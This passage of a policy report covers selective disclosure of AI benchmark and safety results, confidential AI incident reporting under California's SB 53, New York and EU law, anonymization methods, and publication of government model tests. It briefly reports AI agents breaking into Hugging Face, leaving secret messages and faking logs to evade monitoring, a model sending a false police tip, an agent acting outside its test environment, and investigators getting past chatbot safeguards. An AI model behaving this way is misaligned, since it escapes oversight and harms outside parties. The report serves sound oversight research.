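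If a model gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. A report that gives only the 5% figure is accurate but understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

### The best of many runs

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, because each score is partly luck.

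To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model. Those scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that such gaps are within the expected statistical noise, and that any developer may submit as many private versions as capacity allows. The operator is right about the noise, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing its best score. The margins of error on the identical copies' scores were about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

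Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky score, but not how much it gained. They recommended that the operator publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, last updated in September 2025, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models and points readers to a public log of changes in method.

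### Changed test settings

Developers can also improve their results by changing the model or the conditions between tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been genuine, but no single model produced all of them.

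The choice of comparisons can also mislead. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that developers choose which rivals to include and usually rerun the rivals' tests themselves. They may put more work into getting their own model to perform well. In the nine-model audit, two different automated judges rated the three commercial systems safer than all the open models. But the order of those three changed with the judge and the benchmark, so a company could look for a combination in which it came first.

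Settings can also change after publication. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare successive versions of their models. But it found no public mechanism that ties those results to the model customers are using. Google's cloud platform, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so test results from January may describe a different model from the one customers get under the same name in June.

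### Unreported tests and missing context

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the benchmarks, from a sample of 56, that appeared in recent model releases. The only bias benchmark listed for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. BBQ was also the only one listed for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The paper lists none for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Most likely OpenAI thought other tests mattered more, but a reader can't tell whether it ran a bias benchmark and didn't report it, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

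Incidents also go unreported. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing Chat assistant, which became deceptive and aggressive with some users in early 2023.

Sometimes a developer publishes a score but omits an important fact about the test. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it promoted the model's results on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation and agreed with its maker to keep their partnership secret until the release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the benchmark. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers would probably have trusted it less if they had known.

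### Summaries that are softer than the data

A developer can also publish a summary that is accurate but much vaguer than the evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. Such a mention may reassure readers even if the evaluators had only two days to work and found serious problems.

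Averages can also mislead. A model that refuses every harmful request in nine categories and only 80% in the tenth averages 98% if the categories are the same size. If the tenth category is help with biological weapons, a reader who sees only the average misses the most important result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave scores by category for several versions of the model, so readers could check for weak categories.

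### How common is selective reporting?

It's hard to say how often partial disclosure misleads, because unreported results are hard to count. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in reporting. Those results cover at most about 3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Most of the other pairs are blank because nobody has the money or interest to run every test on every model, but so many innocent gaps make it easy to hide a bad result among them.

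There are some signs of selective disclosure. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside testers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' developers did, though differences in test settings could explain part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites analyses in which the quality of reporting on outside audits has declined.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading labs had reported and ten that they had not. If labs were training for the reported benchmarks or publishing only flattering scores, models should look better on the reported ones. The study found no statistically significant difference, which counts against widespread exaggeration of general ability, but with only 19 benchmarks it could miss a modest effect. It also treated a benchmark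 as reported if any leading lab had ever published a score on it, so it would not detect a lab leaving out one model's bad result. Finally, it measured ability, and labs may have more reason to hide poor safety results.

The bias may also differ between sources. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that developers' reports may emphasize the defenses they tested and omit attacks that nobody ran or results that are difficult to disclose. Academics who test the same models have the opposite incentive, since a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Reading both kinds of report helps, but their biases may not cancel out.

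### What published facts reveal about hidden options

The choice of which facts to publish can also reveal too much. In *Montrose*, the court protected the staff summaries from disclosure because they would show which evidence the EPA's advisers thought important. In December 2026, cryptographers guessed at the hidden weaknesses from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance. Readers can sometimes trace an anonymous incident to a company from the facts chosen for publication.

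An AI agency could expose its options like this. Suppose that it seriously considers suspending a model in 20% of its cases. When it does, its staff nearly always count the hospitals that depend on the model, because they need to know who would be harmed, and the agency publishes the count in 90% of those cases. In other cases it publishes such a count only 10% of the time. Anyone who sees a hospital count in a notice can now work out the chance that suspension is under consideration:

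(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The number of hospitals is accurate, and the agency may not have intended to reveal anything. But readers who had put the chance of suspension at 20% now put it at 69%, and the developer's customers may start to leave.

Withholding the count would keep the option confidential but deprive hospitals of useful information. Publishing the count for every incident, whatever the agency is considering, would be better. Readers could then infer nothing about the options from the count, and their estimate would stay at 20%. However, staff would have to collect some figures they don't need.

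This doesn't work for tests that staff design for a particular option. If the agency tests how well the coding agent works without network access, anyone who sees the result will guess that it is thinking of cutting the agent off. It might reasonably hold back that result until the decision. But if it can do so without telling readers, it can also hold back inconvenient results, and readers are again unsure which results exist. The agency could add a standard sentence to every notice saying that it may have further tests, and publish the full list with the options paper. The fallback date would then limit how long it could hide a test by failing to decide.

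### Rules for publishing

The most useful rule is to announce in advance what a report will contain. Scientists do something similar when they *preregister* a study, recording their plan before they see the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is needed more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can run hundreds and report the one that worked. The plan can fix the measures and decision thresholds, and researchers can still explore other questions if they label that work as exploratory.

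*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, requires a developer to say what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. An agency that wants to keep its options confidential could likewise deposit a statement with a third party, such as "we will consider suspension if the agent breaks out in more than two of 20 runs", and publish it after the decision. The option would stay confidential until then, and the agency couldn't change the threshold after seeing the result.

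Published thresholds need a record of changes too. If a developer quietly relaxes its standard, a model can pass a test this year that it would have failed last year. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies unannounced changes to the safety frameworks in which AI developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It also describes a monitor, run by the nonprofit Midas Project, that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including some that the companies did not announce.

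Another rule is to use a fixed format, so that readers can see when an item is missing. For reviews by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a published summary that covers the scope, the evaluators' access, the main findings, the uncertainties and the recommendations. The developer could point out factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed, but the evaluators would control the text. The paper also warns that disclosing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security.

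Finally, results should be published whether they are good or bad. Medicine has moved in this direction after scandals over hidden drug trials. According to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*, new UK regulations on registering drug trials took effect on April 28, 2026. For AI, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering tests before running them, keeping null results, and publishing lists of tests with the versions used.

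In the coding-agent case, these rules would settle most of what the day-30 notice contains before the break-in. The agency would already have published a form with spaces for the model's version, every standard test, the number of runs, the number of failures, and the accounts and hospitals affected. Staff would fill in every space, writing "not tested" or "withheld for security" where that was true. They could add other facts in a separate section, so readers would know that staff had chosen them.

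## Turning confidential incident reports into public summaries

Under California's rules for AI incidents, developers report to the state in confidence, and officials then write one anonymized summary a year. This is quite different from a published day-30 notice. The rules come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. They are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal website CounselStack reproduces.

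### What a developer has to report

The duty falls on *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed that threshold. These developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. Its reporting form must ask for at least four things:

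- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident"
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

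The four required items don't include the date of discovery, so the OES couldn't use them to check whether a report was on time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A form with only the July date would make the company look slow to report, while one with only the September date would hide how long its monitoring missed the problem. The law sets a minimum, so the OES could ask for the dates of both the incident and its discovery without an amendment.

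### What the state does with the reports

The OES must review the reports it gets from developers, and may review reports from the public. The law sets no deadline for these reviews. The OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

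The public can't obtain the reports, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. The exemption has no end date and covers facts as well as opinions. An OES memo on what to do about an incident is not on the list of exempt documents, so under the ordinary law, officials who want to withhold its advice generally have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The date of the incident therefore has stronger protection than the state's options for responding to it, which nearly reverses the usual rule of protecting advice more than facts. A requester could receive the advice with the facts blacked out.

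Starting on January 1, 2027, the OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. It must leave out anything that would compromise:

- a developer's trade secrets
- a developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- US national security

The OES must also leave out anything another law prohibits it from disclosing. Protecting the state's own deliberations isn't a listed reason for omitting information, so the OES can't omit a fact just because it hasn't decided how to respond. But it doesn't have to mark its omissions, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

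Because the public reports are annual, the public may wait a year or more for information the government gets in 15 days. If a developer reports an incident on January 20, 2027, it will first appear in the report due on January 1, 2028, and it can wait another year if the OES hasn't finished its review by then. Yet the findings at the start of the bill, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe mandatory reporting as a way to give both the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

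The OES has to send the annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. Section 22757.13 doesn't tell the OES to publish the report, but anyone could request it, because the exemption from the Public Records Act covers only what developers and employees submit. The state keeps an online register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, with a column for links. The register's entry for this report, State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

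The annual report could become less complete in the future. The OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's rules, and a developer may then choose to follow that instead. The federal rules don't have to require any report to California, so incidents could be missing from the state's summary because developers had begun reporting them to Washington. The annual report should include the number of developers that have made that choice.

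### Where things stood in early December 2026

The first annual report was not yet due. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the confidential online portal the OES had opened, but not how the OES decides which events qualify. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a separate review of who counts as a frontier developer, also due by January 1, 2027.

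The Legislature hadn't amended the incident rules. In November the state published recommendations from an expert panel that Newsom had convened. The recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that they aren't binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, and legislators could introduce bills from December 7.

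### Why the law didn't cover the summer break-ins

An event must fit one of four descriptions, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, to count as a critical safety incident. The table compares these descriptions with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test of their hacking ability.

| What the law covers | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
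| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one event | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Debatable |

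Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An OES spokesperson told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither quotation addresses the deception clause. Mission Local also reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests doesn't clearly apply. The OES could still argue that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Publishing the OES's reasoning as guidance would help developers and wouldn't reveal company secrets.

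SB 53 didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, Mission Local reports. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes SB 1047, his broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI hack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked for a stronger law. It wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

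The first annual report could list no incidents, even though the Governor's office counted "dozens" of cases that year of models escaping tests and exploiting flaws on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Readers wouldn't know whether nothing had qualified, developers had missed incidents or developers had failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The OES could help by publishing how many reports it received and how many it judged not to qualify.

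### What New York and the European Union make public

As Sidhu and colleagues note, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. It would therefore probably miss the same break-ins. An earlier version of the act covered only much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would issue annual reports.

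The EU has two separate reporting channels. Under one, Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance explains which events count, including harm that an AI system causes indirectly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes that Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but that lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

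Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office instead, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what each report must include, such as a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and what the developer did to fix it. Developers must update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports are much more useful than California's four items, but the public doesn't see them.

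Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to protect inspections and investigations. Neither channel requires a public summary of incidents. Someone could ask the Commission for a report under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations would probably apply.

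| System | Who receives the report, and when | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| California | OES, within 15 days of discovery | An anonymous annual summary, if the state posts it or someone requests it |
| New York | A state office, within 72 hours | An annual report |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days | No required summary |
| EU, general-purpose models | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days, then updates | No required summary |
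| EU, aviation | The national aviation authority, within 72 hours of the organization learning of it | An annual review of anonymous data, trends and action taken |

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government testers, not from the reporting systems.

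### How aviation removes identities

The EU's Regulation 376/2014 is a good model for publishing confidential reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report certain safety events, and their organizations pass the reports to a national authority. The law defines two levels of redaction. *Disidentified* information omits personal data, such as names and addresses, and people who work on aviation safety can use it. *Anonymized* information also omits the names of the organizations involved and any other details that could reveal the identity of the reporter or a third party.

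Each country must publish a safety review at least once a year. It contains anonymized totals, identifies trends and describes what the authorities have done. Countries may also publish anonymized versions of individual reports. California has no similar requirement to describe the state's response.

The regulation also encourages candor. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers generally may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as willful misconduct. Section 22757.13 gives AI developers no such protection. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. GovAI suggests testing a *safe harbor*, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

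Anonymity is easier in aviation because Europe has hundreds of airlines, airports and maintenance firms. A report of a bird hitting an engine on takeoff could come from any of dozens of carriers, while a report of an experimental AI agent breaking into a model-sharing website fits only one company. The aviation rule bars details that would let readers infer an identity, and deleting the company's name from an AI incident report would do very little to meet that standard.

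### An example with six incidents

Suppose the Legislature widens SB 53 to cover break-ins, and the next year five developers report six incidents. The OES publishes this summary without naming anyone:

| Type of incident | Number | Involving internal use | Average days until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to another organization's system | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Evasion of the developer's monitoring | 2 | 2 | 40 |
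| Physical injury | 1 | 0 | 61 |

In March, newspapers had reported that a model from Developer C injured a technician while running laboratory equipment. The table lists only one injury, so anyone who remembers the story knows that the entry is Developer C's. They also learn that the company took 61 days to discover what its model had done, a delay it had never made public.

Developers can learn even more, because they know their own figures. The two cases of evasion came from Developers A and B, and A knows that it took 30 days to discover its own. The two cases took 80 days in total, so A can work out that B took 50.

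The row for break-ins has a different problem. All three involved internal use, so anyone who learns that a developer had a break-in also learns that it happened during internal use, even without knowing which of the three it was. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) faced a similar difficulty in a report published in November 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The GAO named the four platforms but left their names out of the detailed findings. Because it obtained usable attack information from all four, leaving out the names couldn't hide the main result.

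### Why hiding small numbers doesn't work

Statistical agencies often protect people by *suppressing* small counts, or leaving blank any figure below some minimum, commonly three or five. With a minimum of three, the OES would have to blank out the rows for evasion and physical injury, which contain half the incidents. With a minimum of five, it would have to blank out all three rows.

Choosing different categories wouldn't help much. The OES can divide six incidents into at most two groups of three or one group of five. If it counted by developer instead, at least four of the five would have fewer than three incidents, assuming each developer reported at least one. Suppression also removes the rarest events first, which in this example means the only incident in which somebody was hurt.

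If the total is public, readers can subtract the three break-ins from six and see that the two blank rows add up to three. If both are below three, one must be 1 and the other 2. To prevent this, the OES would also have to hide the total or the break-ins, which would leave almost nothing to publish.

Comparing successive reports can also undo suppression. Each of California's annual reports covers new incidents, so they shouldn't overlap, but the OES might reasonably add running totals to show a trend. Suppose the first report gives five break-ins, discovered after 20 days on average, and the next gives a running total of six, with an average of 30 days. Both figures meet a minimum of five. But anyone can work out how long the new one took:

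(6 × 30) − (5 × 20) = 80 days

The same can happen when the OES corrects an earlier total, or when two states group the same incidents differently. California and New York use the same definition and cover many of the same companies. If California published its incidents by type and New York published them by month, readers might be able to match the two lists.

Another technique is to add a small random number to each count. The US Census Bureau did something like this with the 2020 census. An error of one or two hardly matters in the population of a large town, but it would in a count of incidents. With a common setting (Laplace noise with a scale of 1), a true count of one would round to a different number about 60% of the time.

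All these methods would work better with more reports. If there were 60 incidents in the same proportions, the table would show 30, 20 and 10, and no row would need suppressing. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, mainly so that others can learn from them. Better anonymity would be a side benefit. But a large total can still expose a company that accounts for most of it. If one developer had 27 of the 30 break-ins, the published figure would be close to its own.

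### Coarser categories, later stories or named reports

The OES could use broader categories, publishing "six incidents, one of them with an injury" and leaving out the other details. This would tell readers little about any company beyond what was already in the news. It could also combine several years. Three years like the example would give counts of 9, 6 and 3 incidents, which all meet a minimum of three, though the last falls short of five. The periods shouldn't overlap, because readers could subtract one total from another. Combining years works for tracking trends, but the figures would come too late for a legislator who wants to know whether break-ins are getting more common this year.

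Broad categories also don't help engineers prevent the next incident. Hoefer describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A table would reduce this to "agent acted outside its test environment". With the full story, other developers can check what their own agents do when a practice environment breaks.

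Publishing such stories after a delay serves that purpose better. A delay gives developers time to fix the flaw and investigators time to finish their work. It does little for anonymity, because the news coverage stays online. The OES should therefore assume that readers will identify the developer, and include only facts it would be willing to publish next to the company's name. Current law may not allow such stories, because it calls for information that is both anonymized and aggregated, and a story about one incident is not an aggregate.

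Reports that name the company are the most useful, since readers can compare them with the company's own statements and past record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have publicized incidents under their own names. The OES could ask every developer for permission to publish its report, with sensitive details removed. Companies would probably agree more readily when the report made them look good, so selective disclosure would again be a problem. If the OES also published the number of refusals, readers would at least know how many reports were missing, and a company with a fairly harmless incident would have a reason to agree.

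California already names companies in driverless-car testing, another field with few competitors. Companies that test on its roads must file collision reports, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles posts online. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats these reports as a rare source of reliable data, because news-based databases miss minor events and overrepresent famous ones.

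The best argument against requiring summaries to name companies is that companies might report fewer incidents. A car crash usually has witnesses, but a break-in by an AI agent may be visible only in the developer's logs, and the developer is the first to decide whether it must be reported. A company that expects bad publicity might decide that a borderline event doesn't meet the threshold. Clearer definitions and outside reports would both make that harder. SB 53 lets the public report incidents, and a company that an agent has broken into has good reason to do so.

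A reasonable compromise would be to require summaries to name the developer when an incident is already public and the developer has acknowledged it, because anonymity then protects very little. For other incidents, the OES could publish broad counts immediately and a narrative account once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a year at the latest. Requiring names would take an amendment, and publishing a separate series of narrative accounts probably would too.

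### What a summary should contain

The annual counts need a denominator too, since a rise in reports may reflect more use or more media attention rather than more danger, as Abraham and colleagues explain. For driverless cars, they divide by miles driven. AI agents have no obvious equivalent, but the OES could ask each developer how many hours its agents ran and publish the combined total. It should also publish how many developers the law covers, how many reports didn't qualify, and how many items it left out on each legal ground.

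An account of an individual incident needs more technical detail than California's form requires. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should record. Their suggestions include the tools the agent could use, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much it could do without human approval. They also warn that such records can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. Most of this detail belongs in the confidential report, with a short description in the public one.

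The coding agent from the earlier example could produce this confidential entry: "On June 3 an agent running our unreleased model found a password in a test file, logged in to a customer's server and copied data from 340 accounts. We discovered this on June 20 and reported it on July 2." The public version might read:

> Between April and June, an AI agent under test found a working password in a file, used it to enter another organization's server, and copied data from several hundred accounts. The developer discovered this two to four weeks later and reported it within the legal deadline. It has removed passwords from its test files and limited the agent's network access. The state's response is under review.

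The public version leaves out the company, the model, and the exact date and count, but another developer could still learn to check its own test files for passwords. The customer will recognize the incident, and so will reporters if the customer has told its users. They would then learn how long the developer took to notice, which is embarrassing but isn't a trade secret or a security risk.

The last line gives the stage the state has reached without listing the options it is considering. As with the hospital count, varied wording could reveal an option, so the OES should choose from a few fixed phrases, such as "under review", "action taken" and "closed without action".

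## Publishing the results of government model tests

California's emergency office mostly depends on what developers tell it. Governments can also collect their own data by testing models, and the results are usually easier to publish than incident reports because a test has no victim to protect. US officials published detailed results for some models until June 2026, when the White House reportedly told the testers to stop. The administration then wrote a framework for reviewing new models before release, which it also kept secret. A lawsuit over the framework depends partly on whether it is a decision or still a policy option.

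### What one American report contained

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with *open weights*, which anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives scores for it and three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
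|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | CAISI took them from a university's platform | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |

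DeepSeek's own figures show the model performing about as well as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's show it performing as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap is only 6 or 7 points on the two benchmarks with public questions, and more than 30 on the other three. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would have kept it from choosing them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

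The report also includes the details a skeptical reader would want. CAISI described its hardware settings and the limits it put on each run, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out mistakes in its setup. It warned that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and that DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles was an estimate from a sample. It published the PortBench scores but withheld the tasks, which is sensible because a developer could train a model on them.

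The eight-month gap is an estimate. CAISI modeled the chance that an AI model solves a task as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It then put abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of 28. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

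The estimate involved judgement, such as giving the five fields equal weight, and another team might have arrived at six months or ten. But CAISI published its method with the result, so readers can see where judgement came in. This is a good way to treat estimates that are hard to classify as either fact or opinion.

The report gives no advice on what to do with the model. CAISI had gone a little further in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that security flaws and censorship in earlier DeepSeek models might pose risks to developers, consumers and national security. That warning is a judgement, but it falls well short of recommending a ban.

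These were easy cases, because the public could already download the models and CAISI owed DeepSeek no confidentiality. An American developer that gives the government access to an unreleased model will normally expect some say over what the government publishes.

### The halt in June 2026

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI security (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models internally. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House statement it quoted gave no reason for the halt. Some officials saw the move as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing.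 OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged officials to preserve the center's powers.

In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Republican senator Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

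The halt lasted well beyond the summer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on November 8, found that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

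The center still publishes guidance, but it has stopped publishing test results for particular models. In October, it helped produce ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do a task, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

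A private partner has published some results instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically about 50% accurate. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. These results are useful, but Scale sells services to AI developers and has commercial reasons not to embarrass them.

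Security concerns don't explain such a broad halt. The executive order calls for a classified process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and hacking was only one of the five fields in the DeepSeek report. Officials could have removed the hacking row and published the other eight. They also linked the halt to the time needed to carry out the order, but its deadlines passed at the beginning of August.

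### Testers and scientists who don't make the decision

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts the UK institute's central role in British oversight of advanced AI with the weak position of its American counterpart. When the UK government set up the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator or certify any model as safe. In 2024, the institute said it would publish some of its evaluation results, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive material, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

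British testers don't decide whether a model can be sold, so their files should contain few papers on policy options, and publishing a score reveals little about what ministers might do. The weakness is that the institute publishes only a selection of its results. If it doesn't list every model it has tested, a reader can't tell an untested model from one with an unpublished bad result, as in Dye's model of disclosure.

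Governments can publish test results for American companies' new models. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each within about a month of the model's release.

The International AI Safety Report separates evidence from advice more strictly. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the existing safeguards. It describes ways to manage the risks but doesn't recommend policies. About 30 countries nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the text. This arrangement lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the evidence.

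The design has limits as a model for a testing agency. The report draws mainly on published research, so its writers rarely have to decide what to withhold. Choosing which studies matter also involves judgement, as the court recognized in *Montrose*, and including a chapter on a safeguard suggests that governments ought to consider it. The feature most worth copying is the writers' control of the text. A testing agency could let developers and officials comment on a draft while its own scientists decided what to write about the results.

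### Executive Order 14409

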